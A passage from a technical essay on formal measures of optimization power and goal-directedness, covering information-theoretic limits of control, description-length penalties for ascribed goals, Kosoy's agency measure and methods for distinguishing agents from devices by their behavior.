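$$D(R\,\|\,P)=\sum_{y\in A}R(y)\log_2\frac{R(y)}{P(A)\,P(y\mid A)}=D\big(R\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid A)\big)-\log_2P(A).$$

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when *R* is the confined baseline. The minimum is therefore −log<sub>2</sub>*P*(*A*), which is the optimization power of *x*. If the baseline came first, the minimum would be infinite whenever anything worse than *x* has positive probability.

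So Yudkowsky's score and Garrabrant's reversed one differ only in what they count as doing at least as well. For the middle outcome of the example, guaranteeing a utility of at least 3 takes 0.58 bits, but averaging 3 takes 0.12. Repeating the baseline's choice shows what these numbers mean. If the baseline picks an outcome 1,000 times, the chance that every result has a utility of at least 3 is about 2<sup>−585</sup>. The chance that the results average at least 3 is roughly 2<sup>−123</sup>, by a standard theorem about large deviations from the average.

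### Whether optimization needs utilities

Altair later gave up looking for a utility-based measure. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* he describes what a system optimizes for as an ordering and "emphatically not a utility function". He treats an agent as a special kind of optimizer that needs utilities only because it also has to choose between actions with uncertain results.

His example, in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, has five states ranked from A up to E. An agent in state C can take a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, or a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. If the states are evenly spaced, the two gambles are equally good, so the choice depends on the spacing. Natural selection involves no such choice, because mutations arise at random and some of them die out. Gradient descent, which trains most AI systems, only adjusts numbers in whatever direction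 reduces an error. Altair allowed that someone might still find a way to describe these processes as calculating expected utility.

One commenter questioned whether the line is so clear. If a ball rolling down a hill gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one, perhaps those frequencies can serve as weights. The commenter acknowledged that it would be rather circular to infer a utility function from a system's typical behavior and then use it to score that behavior. Altair answered that he works with deterministic systems, which follow a single path, so nothing in them happens more or less often.

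This does remove the counterexample, which arises only when we average scores over a gamble. But then Altair can't average scores either, as his counterfactual optimization does over many starting states. With eight equally likely states, moving from X4 to X6 and moving from X6 to X7 both count as 1 bit. They count equally because of the baseline, not the ranking, and whether anyone should care about them equally depends on their utilities.

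### Difficult or desirable

Strict monotonicity requires more desirable outcomes to score higher. A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* thought the score should instead depend on how difficult an outcome is to achieve. Someone trying to maximize their income could take a menial job, or get away with an armed robbery that brings in less money. Under strict monotonicity the job must score higher, even though the robbery seems to take more optimization.

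The reply called this reasonable but defended the requirement in two ways. Perhaps only useful optimization deserves credit, and a successful robbery isn't very impressive if the robber neither enjoys it nor makes much money. How good a result someone gets may also indicate how many options they had, which the result's difficulty doesn't, since people don't usually aim for difficulty.

Garrabrant's idea allows for both views because it involves two quantities. With the baseline second, securing the middle outcome of the example disturbs the baseline by 1.58 bits, but a disturbance of 0.12 bits would have done as well. The 1.58 bits are closer to what the commenter wanted to measure, and the 0.12 bits are the score. A successful robbery could cause a large disturbance and have a small score.

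Neither number measures physical effort. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, a commenter described a wall with ten rows of ten cubbyholes and ten heavy rocks. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row and another wants them in the top row. Each goal is one of about 17 trillion possible arrangements, so each takes 44 bits if all arrangements are equally likely, but filling the top row is much harder work.

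Wentworth replied that effort matters because energy is limited. Energy spent on lifting rocks could have brought about other things the person wants, so a measure that covered the rest of the world would take that loss into account. The commenter was not convinced and gave the example of spending the same energy on turning either one enormous die or a thousand small ones to a chosen face. If all faces are equally likely under the baseline, turning the enormous die counts as 2.6 bits and turning the small dice counts as 2,585.

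## How much information a system needs to narrow outcomes

Narrowing outcomes takes a minimum amount of energy, whatever the objects weigh. The world-saving switch in *Measuring Optimization Power* loses one bit of entropy when we force it to 1. The laws of physics never merge two states of the whole world into one, so if the switch ends up at 1 whether it started at 0 or at 1, some trace of its old position has to survive elsewhere, such as in the photon of waste heat. By *Landauer's principle*, forcing the switch releases at least *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2 of heat, where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules.

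Entropy can fall relative to the preference ordering even though the second law of thermodynamics forbids total entropy from falling. Suppose the switch and the photon each have two possible states, which gives four combinations. At first we know the photon's state but not the switch's, and afterwards we know the switch's state but not the photon's. Two combinations are possible both times, so total entropy stays at 1 bit. But the preference ordering ranks combinations only by the switch's state, so both of the remaining combinations are now among the best.

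Yudkowsky overstates the case when he adds that the second law would prohibit optimization if our preferences didn't separate the things we care about from everything else. Someone who gave each of the four combinations a different rank could still turn the two possible combinations into the two they rank highest, though they couldn't guarantee the best one. And if we already know that the switch is at 0, we can flip it to 1 without removing any uncertainty, so no entropy has to be moved elsewhere.

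### Looking before acting

We can force the switch to 1 without knowing where it was. If we can only flip it, we have to look first and flip it only if it is at 0, because flipping a switch in an unknown position leaves it in an unknown position. The trace of the old position is then in our memory instead of in a photon.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, showed in 2000 how much looking can help. Each bit of information that a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could without looking. Touchette and Lloyd (2001), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, state the theorem more carefully:

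$$H(X)-H(X')\le\Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max}+I(X;C).$$

*X* is the system's state before the controller acts, *X*′ is the state afterwards, and *C* is the action. The left side is the fall in entropy. On the right, *I*(*X*;*C*) is the mutual information between state and action, which is zero if the controller doesn't observe the state. The other term is the largest fall in entropy, over all starting distributions, that any action can cause when the controller doesn't observe the state.

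The proof considers one action at a time. Among the occasions when the controller takes action *c*, the state has some distribution, usually narrower than the original one because the controller chose *c* partly by looking. A blind controller that started from this narrower distribution and always took action *c* would get the same results, so the entropy can't fall by more than the blind maximum. Averaging over the actions gives

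$$H(X'\mid C)\ge H(X\mid C)-\Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max},$$

where *H*(*X* | *C*) is the average entropy that remains once we know the action. Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the result, so *H*(*X*′) is at least as large as *H*(*X*′ | *C*). Subtracting from *H*(*X*) then gives the theorem, because *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *C*) is the mutual information.

A controller might be able to flip any of three random bits but not set them. Each combination of flips only rearranges the eight possible states, so the controller can't reduce entropy without observing the bits. If it sees the first bit and flips it whenever it is 0, that bit always ends up as 1. Four equally likely states remain, so entropy has fallen from 3 bits to 2. By the theorem, no other use of that one observation could reduce entropy further.

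The controller could just as well make the first bit 0, which would reduce entropy by the same amount. The theorem limits how much a controller can narrow the outcomes, but it doesn't determine whether the remaining outcomes are good.

A faulty sensor provides less information. If it misreports the first bit 10% of the time, the mutual information is 0.53 bits, and the controller can reduce the entropy of the three bits by that full amount, from 3 to 2.47. The reduction can also be smaller than the mutual information. If a single bit is 1 only 20% of the time and the controller uses the same sensor to try to make it 0, the mutual information is 0.36 bits, but entropy falls by only 0.25. A report of 0 is right 97% of the time, while a report of 1 is right only 69% of the time, because the bit is usually 0 to begin with. The report therefore still carries information about the final value of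 the bit, which accounts for the missing 0.1 bits.

### Keeping a system from drifting

The blind maximum can also be negative, which means that entropy rises whatever a blind controller does. Touchette and Lloyd's example is the logistic map, a simple rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next:

$$x_{n+1}=rx_n(1-x_n).$$

For some values of *r* the sequence is chaotic. At *r* = 3.7825, a small uncertainty about *x* grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average, which adds 0.59 bits of entropy. A controller can hold *x* near a chosen value by making small adjustments to *r*, but only if it gathers at least 0.59 bits of information per step. To keep *x* within a given interval, its sensor has to detect differences of about two thirds of the interval's width. In simulations with about 10,000 trajectories, Touchette and Lloyd found that a standard control method came close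 to this limit when the sensor reported which cell of a grid *x* was in. The method did clearly worse when the sensor instead added Gaussian noise.

In *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026) derive a general lower limit on the information a controller needs to hold a noisy system in a steady state. The controller must gain information at least as fast as the system's entropy would rise without control. For example, if noise flips a bit with a probability of 10% at each step, a controller that always restores it needs 0.47 bits per step. They also find that the best strategy is often to reverse the uncontrolled motion, in a probabilistic sense. Such strategies reach or approach the limit in several applications, including microbial navigation.

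Preventing a decline therefore doesn't always require information. If a room always gets untidy in exactly the same way, a robot can tidy it by repeating a fixed routine with its sensors off. It needs its sensors only if the mess is unpredictable.

### One observed bit can unlock many

In 2023, John Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can make possible. He considered a system that tries to bring about a randomly chosen goal, and he measured optimization by how much information the outcome gives about that goal, rather than by entropy. A system that can produce any of 1,024 outcomes on request performs 10 bits of optimization. This measure resembles empowerment, which is how much information a system's actions can carry to its own sensors.

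He conjectured that observing *k* bits could add at most *k* bits of optimization. A lock that copies a message is a counterexample. The lock has a random 50-bit password and a blank display. The system submits a guess along with a message a million bits long. The display shows the message if the guess is right and stays blank otherwise. A system that doesn't know the password guesses correctly once in 2<sup>50</sup> tries, so it performs about a billionth of a bit of optimization. A system that has seen the 50-bit password performs a million bits.

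Even a one-bit password refutes the conjecture. Without it, the system guesses right half the time and performs about 500,000 bits of optimization, so seeing that one bit adds another 500,000. Since the message can be as long as we like, there is no limit to how much one bit can add. Wentworth suspected that the gain might still be limited relative to what the system could do before, because here it only doubles. But doubling can't be the whole rule, because looking at a switch that we can only flip raises optimization from zero to one bit.

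The lock doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, because the theorem is about narrowing outcomes. Once the goal is fixed, the display is certain to be blank before the system acts, and what it will show afterwards is also certain. Its entropy is zero both times, so the system has steered the display without reducing its entropy.

The lock is a harder test of the theorem if its display starts with a million random bits, which the message overwrites when the password is right. A system that has observed only 50 bits then reduces entropy by a million bits. The theorem allows a fall of up to 1,000,050 bits, which is the 50 observed bits plus a blind maximum of a million. The blind maximum is that large because it covers every starting distribution, including those in which the password is already certain and a blind controller can always submit it. If we calculated it only from the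 actual start, where the password is random, it would be about a billionth of a bit and the theorem would be false. The original statement in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* doesn't mention that the maximum must cover every starting distribution, but the later paper makes this explicit.

Allowing any starting distribution makes the theorem true but much less informative. If we see someone open the lock every time, we can't use the theorem to conclude that they know the password, because the fall in entropy is no larger than the blind maximum.

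The 50 bits don't include knowledge of which lock the password opens or what the lock does, and the password is of little use without that knowledge. The lock also obeys the second law of thermodynamics. If the world can't erase information, the lock can't overwrite the random display. It has to swap the display's old contents with the message, so the million random bits end up wherever the message was stored.

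### Bits lost over a distance

Wentworth also proved that the number of bits of optimization can't increase with distance from the optimizer. Here he measures bits differently, as the KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes with the optimizer and the distribution under a baseline. The optimizer's actions *A* influence something nearby, *M*, which influences something further away, and so on, and the divergence can't increase from one step to the next.

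The proof splits the divergence of the pair (*A*, *M*) in two ways. Write *P* for the distribution with the optimizer and *R* for the baseline. The actions respond differently in the two cases, but *M* responds to any given action in the same way, so all of the pair's divergence comes from the actions:

$$D(P_A\|R_A)=D(P_{A,M}\|R_{A,M})=D(P_M\|R_M)+D(P_{A\mid M}\|R_{A\mid M}).$$

The last term is the average divergence that remains in the actions once we know *M*. It can't be negative, so the divergence of *M* is at most that of the actions.

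Suppose a speaker answers a yes-or-no question, and the answer passes through a line of people who each reverse it 10% of the time. Measured against a speaker who answers at random, one who always says yes produces 1 bit of optimization. This falls to 0.53 bits after the answer passes through one person, 0.32 after two, and 0.20 after three.

This is closely related to the *data processing inequality*, a standard rule of information theory which says that processing a message can't add information about its source. If people pass an answer down a line, the last person can't learn more about the original from the message than the people who passed it on knew. The same mathematics gives a version of the second law of thermodynamics, because when the baseline is uniform at every step, a shrinking divergence from it means rising entropy.

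The theorem helps explain the earlier example of two buttons, one of which brings about the best possible world and the other produces a taco. Compared with pressing a button at random, always pressing the first one performs 1 bit of optimization on the buttons and therefore at most 1 bit on the world. But if the baseline is that nobody presses anything, pressing a button has a baseline probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite and the theorem sets no limit.

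### Observation as a source of bits

Wentworth's theorem assumes that the optimizer affects the world only through its actions and their effects, and that everything else responds to a given action as it would under the baseline. This fails if the optimizer chooses its actions by looking at the thing it wants to change. Suppose a switch is equally likely to start at 0 or 1. Someone who looks at it and flips it only when it is at 0 flips it half the time, and so does a baseline person who flips it at random, so the divergence between their action distributions is zero. But the switch always ends up at 1 in the first case and half the time in the second, so the divergence between the outcome distributions is 1 bit.

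We can repair this by applying the same proof to the state and the action together. If the state starts with the same distribution in both cases, and the baseline chooses actions without looking, the result is

$$D(P_{X'}\|R_{X'})\le I(X;C)+D(P_C\|R_C).$$

The divergence of the outcome is at most the information the system uses about the state, plus the divergence in how often it takes each action. For the switch, the first term is 1 bit and the second is zero, so the divergence of the outcome is at most 1 bit.

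This formula also accounts for the lock with the blank display. Suppose the baseline submits a random password and a random message. A system that knows the password and always sends the same message makes that message certain to appear, although its baseline probability is 2<sup>−1,000,050</sup>. Of the 1,000,050 bits, 50 come from seeing the password and a million from choosing the message. Without the password, the system's actions would still contain the million bits, but almost none of them would reach the display.

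The formula also connects observation with optimization power. Let the baseline take each action as often as the system does, but without looking, so that the last term is zero. As the earlier comparison with Garrabrant's measure showed, guaranteeing an outcome at least as good as *x* requires a divergence of at least the optimization power of *x*. A system that guarantees such an outcome must therefore have used at least that many bits of information about the state:

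$$\mathrm{OP}(x)\le I(X;C).$$

Opening the lock every time scores 50 bits against this baseline, so anyone who does so must have 50 bits of information about the password.

With a preference ordering, we can use a system's success rate to infer the minimum information it must have. Suppose one of two roads to the airport is closed, each with equal probability, and a driver always arrives. Someone who chose each road equally often without checking would arrive half the time, so the driver must have at least 1 bit of information about the roads. The fall in entropy alone can't show this, because a driver who knows nothing about the roads can also make the result certain by staying at home.

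## Inferring the goal from behavior

A driver who stays at home has failed if she wanted to catch a flight, but has succeeded completely if she wanted to stay there. Any system counts as a perfect optimizer if we assume that it prefers whatever it did to everything else. The earlier scores avoid this problem only if someone states the preference ordering in advance, as the example of the thirty coin tosses showed.

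### Charging for the goal

Yudkowsky's remedy in *Measuring Optimization Power* is to count the bits needed to state the goal. Someone sending a record of events in as few bits as possible may first state what a mind wants and how powerful it is, then use this to shorten the rest of the message. Ascribing the goal is worthwhile only if the whole message gets shorter, including the part that states the goal.

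Suppose a car makes ten trips through a city of 1,024 equally likely blocks, and nine of them end at the airport. Listing the ten destinations takes 100 bits. You can instead use 10 bits to name the airport and 4 to state how reliably the car gets there, choosing from sixteen levels. If you state a reliability of nine in ten, each arrival takes 0.15 bits to report and the one failure takes about 13.3, for a total of about 29 bits. With a single trip, the same method takes 14 bits instead of 10, so one arrival at the airport doesn't justify inferring that the car was trying to get there.

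Yudkowsky says that an observer who has to work out the goal uses some of the evidence to show that there is an optimizer, some to infer its target and some to infer its power. Only what the observer can predict beyond that evidence counts as "epistemic profit".

The charge is large enough to rule out goals invented to fit the outcome. Let *L*(*U*) be the number of bits needed to state a goal *U*, in a language where no complete statement is the beginning of another. In any such language, the sum of 2<sup>−*L*(*U*)</sup> over all goals is at most 1. The earlier bound on lucky scores, 2<sup>−*b*</sup>, holds for each goal fixed in advance. Adding up the bounds for all goals gives

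$$\Pr{}_P\big(\mathrm{OP}_U\ge L(U)+g\ \text{for some }U\big)\le\sum_U2^{-L(U)-g}\le2^{-g}.$$

Even if we search through every possible goal after seeing the outcome, the chance of finding one by luck whose measured optimization exceeds its description length by 20 bits is at most about one in a million. A typical string of thirty coin tosses takes about 30 bits to describe, which cancels the 30 bits of optimization we would measure for the goal of producing exactly that string. The bound holds only if we choose the description language before we see the outcome. Otherwise we could invent a language with a one-bit name for whatever string appeared.

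### The intentional stance

A goal can shorten the description of a system's behavior by more than the length of the goal itself and still be unnecessary. If a coin lands heads thirty times in a row, "it wants to land heads" is a short statement that explains all thirty results, but so is "it always lands heads". Yudkowsky therefore adds a second rule, that there must be no better description that doesn't mention optimization.

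We can use the two rules together to decide when to take Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we work out what a thing rationally ought to do given its beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do that. Dennett contrasts this with the *physical stance*, in which we predict a thing's behavior from the laws of physics and what we know about its makeup. We can apply both stances to the same thing.

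Yudkowsky suggests that a system is better described by a goal if, after we disturb it, we can no longer predict its intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final outcome. Suppose a driver faces twenty roads that may each be open or closed, which makes about a million combinations. A mechanical description of her may need a route for a great many of them, while "she wants to reach the airport" covers them all. A car on rails also normally ends up at the airport, but it stops if something blocks the rails, so a mechanical description is enough.

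*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a similar example from the Go program AlphaGo. Its policy network, which proposes moves, plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but its goal of winning at Go is easy to state. So it can make sense to take the intentional stance toward a system even if it only reacts to the current position.

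The better description depends on who is predicting. Yudkowsky points out that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need the intentional stance to predict people, because it could follow the workings of our brains as we follow the parts of a machine.

### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, combined Yudkowsky's two rules in one formula. She scores a policy, which is a rule that gives the probabilities of a system's actions in each situation. Let *K* be Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest program length. A policy π has a *goal-directed intelligence* of at least *g* if we can find a utility function *U* and a set of beliefs ζ about the environment such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π by *U* and ζ satisfies

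$$K(\pi')\ge K(U)+D(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)+g.$$

Here ζ<sub>0</sub> is the Solomonoff prior over environments. The divergence penalizes ascribing strange beliefs to the agent, and *K*(*U*) penalizes complex goals. Suppose the shortest program that delivers parcels as well as a certain robot is 10,000 bits long. If the goal of delivering parcels takes 2,000 bits to state and the divergence is zero, the robot scores 10,000 − 2,000 = 8,000 bits.

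Stating the goal "do exactly what the robot does" would take about 10,000 bits, so its surplus would be about zero. Someone objected to Kosoy that a small wrapper can always turn a policy into a utility function that rewards following it. She agreed that such a function exists, but replied that her measure gives it a low score, because a high score requires the policy to be much more complex than the goal.

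We can relate Kosoy's measure to optimization power by drawing programs at random, weighted by the Solomonoff prior. If the shortest program that does at least as well takes 10,000 bits, a random program does at least as well with probability roughly 2<sup>−10,000</sup>. Kosoy noted that, for a fixed utility function and fixed beliefs, her measure is "essentially the same" as Yudkowsky's, with policies as the outcomes and simplicity as the baseline.

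Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, define intelligence directly as such a probability, for a baseline mixture ξ of policies. Written with utilities instead of their losses, the score of a policy π is

$$g(\pi\mid U)=-\log_2\Pr{}_{\pi'\sim\xi}\big[U(\pi')\ge U(\pi)\big],$$

where *U*(π) is the expected utility of following π. To infer a goal, Kosoy's later proposal weights each candidate in proportion to 2<sup>*g*−*K*(*U*)</sup>, so a goal gains weight only if its score rises by more than its complexity. The direction of the inequality is easy to get wrong. A commenter on *PreDCA*, a summary of the proposal, found it reversed there, so that a policy better than nearly all the others would have scored almost nothing.

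The baseline has to consist of random programs, because a baseline of random actions would allow invented goals again. Suppose a person makes a million yes-or-no choices and a full description of her brain takes 100,000 bits. Among random sequences of choices, hers has a probability of 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>, so the goal of acting exactly as her brain would act scores a million bits but takes only about 100,000 bits to describe. Among random programs, her brain's program has a probability of about 2<sup>−100,000</sup>, so the score no longer exceeds the length of the description. Using random programs also handles the coin that always lands heads, because a short program produces that result too.

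Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) contains a later version called the algorithmic descriptive agency measure. A policy's score can exceed its complexity by at most a constant, and Kosoy interprets the score as roughly how many of the bits needed to describe the policy contribute to its agency. Changing the machine that runs the programs also shifts the score by at most a constant, a guarantee that Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence lacks. But this guarantee is of little use for simple systems, since a shift of a few hundred bits could be larger than their whole score.

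A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objected that this limit on the score may give some very agentic programs low scores, because explicit optimization algorithms are simple. For example, a short program that searches every line of play would play perfect chess given enough time. If only program length counts, no chess program can score more than the length of that short program, however well it plays.

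Kosoy's original proposal includes a version that avoids this by also penalizing the computing time and memory used to prepare and run the program. The penalty for time is logarithmic, so a brute-force search through all strings of *n* bits adds about as much as *n* bits of program length. The exhaustive chess program then gets a very large penalty, while a fast program that plays well can score high. But someone has to set the relative weights of length, time and memory, just as Yudkowsky needed a common unit for resources when he divided optimization power by them.

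### Agents and devices

Nobody can compute Kosoy's measure exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. Orseau and colleagues use a more practical method that compares how well the two stances predict a system's behavior. They assume that we know where the system begins and ends, and that at each step it receives an input *x* and produces an output *y*.

They first describe the system as a *device*, which is any rule that gives the probabilities of the next output from the inputs and outputs so far. Since we don't know which device it might be, they average the predictions of many devices *d*, each with a weight *w<sub>d</sub>* that it has before any evidence:

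$$M_{\text{device}}(y\mid x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(y\mid x).$$

They then describe it as an *agent*. For each possible goal *u*, they calculate which actions would serve it best in the environment. They assume that the agent chooses one of these with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake with probability ε. Averaging over all values of ε gives a prediction π<sub>*u*</sub>, and averaging over goals gives

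$$M_{\text{agent}}(y\mid x)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y\mid x).$$

Finally, they give both descriptions equal odds at the start and apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_{\text{agent}}(y\mid x)}{M_{\text{agent}}(y\mid x)+M_{\text{device}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The averages penalize complexity. With four equally likely goals, for instance, even the right one starts with a weight of only 1/4.

The test uses a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Each of the four possible goals is to reach a particular balloon. A device can respond only to what is directly in front of it and to its own last move, which gives 24 possible situations. In each situation, the device description starts by giving every move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move *n* times in that situation, the probability of that move rises to (*n* + 1)/(*n*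 + 4).

The agent description needs fewer observations to predict the triangle's moves well if the triangle pursues one of the goals. Suppose there is only one best move at each of 24 steps and the triangle always makes it. Averaged over ε, the agent description gives this sequence a probability of 1/25, while random guessing would get all 24 moves right with a probability of 1/4<sup>24</sup>.

The table shows the results as negative log likelihoods in nats. A lower number means a better prediction, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability.

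| Behavior | Device | Agent | Odds from Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, more than 250 million to 1 |
| Heading straight for a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| Taking a roundabout route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

The roundabout route takes 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it is much stronger evidence of an agent than the direct route to the other balloon. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon on the roundabout route is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. The odds therefore measure how much evidence the triangle's behavior provides that it has one of the four goals, not how well it optimizes.

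When the triangle moves at random, it gets a 92% probability of being a device only because the other description is even worse. Both descriptions are longer than one that gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 every time, which takes 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats. By Yudkowsky's rule, we should ascribe no goal here, because doing so makes the message longer. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, a later measure, compares behavior against random action.

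The result can also depend on which goals we allow. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The device description was 64.5 nats long and the agent description was 92.1, because a single goal makes half of this journey look like a mistake. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the agent to change its goal occasionally, with a probability that falls over time. This shortened the agent description to 30.3 nats, making the same journey overwhelming evidence of an agent.

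The test favors agents in one respect. The agent description uses a complete map of the grid to find the best moves, while a device responds only to the cell in front of it and its last move. A device that could also respond to its location could store the whole route. We therefore can't tell how much of the agent's advantage comes from the goal and how much from the map.

Orseau and colleagues also discuss using every computable device, weighted by simplicity. Some of these devices contain a general planning program and a goal, so they behave exactly like agents. The device description can then be worse than the agent description by at most the length of the planning program in bits, however long we watch. In a programming language with a built-in command for planning, that program might be only a few bits long, and the method could hardly recognize an agent.

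A *speed prior*, which also penalizes devices for computing time, largely removes this limit but causes the opposite problem. The agent description incurs no penalty for the time spent planning, so anything that can be described as an agent may look like one. One suggested correction is to double the number of bits counted for a goal. This might work well in practice, but the result would then depend partly on a correction chosen to produce the right answer.

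### Some goal always fits

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask whether at least one combination of goal and beliefs would make a system's behavior optimal, given everything the system would do in response to any sequence of inputs. This is a simpler question than which description is shorter.

An imaginary environment can represent both the system's goal and its beliefs. It receives the system's actions, sends back sensor readings, and at each step may register a success, which the system may be unable to detect. The system behaves optimally if no other policy has a higher probability of at least one success in this environment. The environment doesn't have to resemble the real one, because it represents what the system believes.

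Every system is optimal for some such environment, because we can imagine one in which success is equally likely whatever the system does. That interpretation predicts nothing, so McGregor and colleagues also ask when a goal and beliefs *specify* a system's behavior, meaning that no other behavior would be optimal. They prove that this is possible if and only if the system is deterministic, so that its outputs never depend on chance.

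The proof has two parts. First, if a system acts at random, we can treat its behavior as a mixture of deterministic policies. Its probability of success is the average of theirs, so it can't be optimal unless they are too. A random policy is therefore never the only optimal one. Second, for any deterministic system, we can imagine an environment in which any deviation from its behavior makes success impossible from then on. For example, each step might bring success with probability 1/2 as long as the system has never deviated. Then only the system's actual behavior is optimal.

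McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and say it challenges methods like that of Orseau and colleagues. The mathematical companion to their paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether we can distinguish agents from other systems by their behavior, even in principle.

The theorem shows that optimality alone can't distinguish agents from devices, since a music box is the perfect optimizer for an environment that requires exactly its tune. But it doesn't refute a method that penalizes goals for the length of their descriptions. Describing that environment requires describing the tune, so treating the music box as an agent doesn't shorten the description. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't determine which interpretations are better, and they doubt that this kind of interpretation would often be useful. The distinction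 between agents and devices therefore depends entirely on how we penalize goals and mechanisms.

They suspect that a better answer might come from limits on a system's abilities, which can make random behavior uniquely optimal. Their example is a version of the absent-minded driver, a problem from game theory. In a simple form, a driver has to take the second exit from a road but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he misses both. His best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which succeeds one time in four.

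### Beliefs and goals together

Behavior depends on beliefs as well as goals. If a driver heads east, she may want to reach the airport and think it is to the east, or want to avoid the airport and think it is to the west. We can't infer either her goal or her belief from her behavior without knowing the other. Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behavior, usually avoids this problem by assuming that we know the environment. Orseau and colleagues do the same when they give the agent a map.

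The beliefs we infer from a system's behavior can differ from what its evidence supports, even if the system is perfectly rational. McGregor and colleagues describe a system that has a 90% chance of having succeeded on its first step but can't tell whether it did. If it succeeded, it would need action A to succeed again. If it failed, it needs action B to succeed. Only the first success matters, so it should always choose B. An observer might conclude that the system believes it failed, although it probably succeeded. Similarly, someone who is 90% sure that the front door is locked may still go back to lock it.

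McGregor and colleagues show that we can always ascribe to a system beliefs that follow Bayes' rule, as long as the system also assumes at each step that it hasn't yet succeeded. They call this *value-laden filtering*, because the goal affects how the beliefs change. Ordinary Bayesian updating also works if we change the imaginary environment so that success happens at most once. Both interpretations fit the same behavior but ascribe different beliefs.

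Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look inside the system instead. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent seeks rewards that depend on a hidden state, which it can observe only indirectly. To interpret a system as solving a POMDP, we assign a belief about the hidden state to each of the system's internal states. The interpretation is consistent if two conditions hold. Whenever an input changes the internal state, the new state's belief must be the one Bayes' rule gives from the old belief and that input. The system's output must also always be the best action for its current belief.

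Their example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that a hidden variable is in the first of two conditions. In state 0, the machine is certain of the second condition. According to the model ascribed to it, the variable then moves to the first condition with a probability of 1/2. The model also gives a certain input a probability of 1/5 in the first condition and 3/5 in the second. After that input, Bayes' rule gives the first condition a probability of

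$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac15}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac15+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac35}=\frac14,$$

and the machine's state does change from 0 to 1/4. The other changes match in the same way, and the outputs follow a known optimal solution to the problem.

In this test, Biehl and Virgo assume we already know how the machine works and ask whether we can consistently give its states a meaning, not whether the intentional stance predicts better than the physical stance. The model can be wrong about the real environment, because the test requires only that the machine reason and act correctly according to the model. But the beliefs must follow Bayes' rule exactly, which excludes any machine whose beliefs only approximate it.

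Looking inside a machine doesn't get rid of invented goals. Take any machine whose next state depends only on its current state and input. We can interpret it as believing that the world contains a hidden copy of its internal state, which changes as its own state does, and that it earns a reward whenever it gives the output it actually gives in that state. Both checks then succeed, because the belief about the copy is always right and the output always earns the reward. A traffic light that runs through a fixed cycle counts as a rational agent whose goal is to show the right color. So we need to penalize complicated interpretations here too, or find some other way to choose between interpretations.

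### Telling goals from mistakes

People make mistakes, so their behavior depends on both their goals and how well they pursue them. Someone who loses every game of chess may be trying to win and failing, or trying to lose and succeeding. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that it is essentially impossible to infer a utility function from behavior alone, partly because we can always invent one that rewards exactly what the system does.

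Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. Let *p* be a person's real way of pursuing goals, including all her errors, and let *U* be her real goal. Together they produce her policy π, so a description of both is also a description of the policy:

$$K(\pi)\le K(p,U)+c.$$

Now let *p*\* be perfect rationality and *U*<sub>π</sub> the goal of doing exactly what π prescribes. We can describe this pair by describing the policy and adding a fixed instruction:

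$$K(p^*,U_\pi)\le K(\pi)+c'.$$

Together these give

$$K(p^*,U_\pi)\le K(p,U)+c+c'.$$

The constants don't depend on the person, so the true explanation can be simpler than the invented one by at most a fixed number of bits. It may be far more complicated, because it includes all the detail of her errors. We can also suppose that she has the opposite goal and is as bad at achieving it as she would be good at achieving the original. This explanation is only a few bits longer and fits her behavior equally well, but it attributes to her the opposite of what she wants.

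Kosoy argues that we can ascribe goals to systems from their behavior, at least if the systems are agentic enough. Her measure selects a goal by which the policy does much better than the goal's complexity would lead us to expect, rather than the shortest explanation of the behavior. The invented goal *U*<sub>π</sub> fails this test because the policy does barely better by it than its complexity would lead us to expect. The reversed goal fails too, because the policy does badly by it and the measure counts only doing well.

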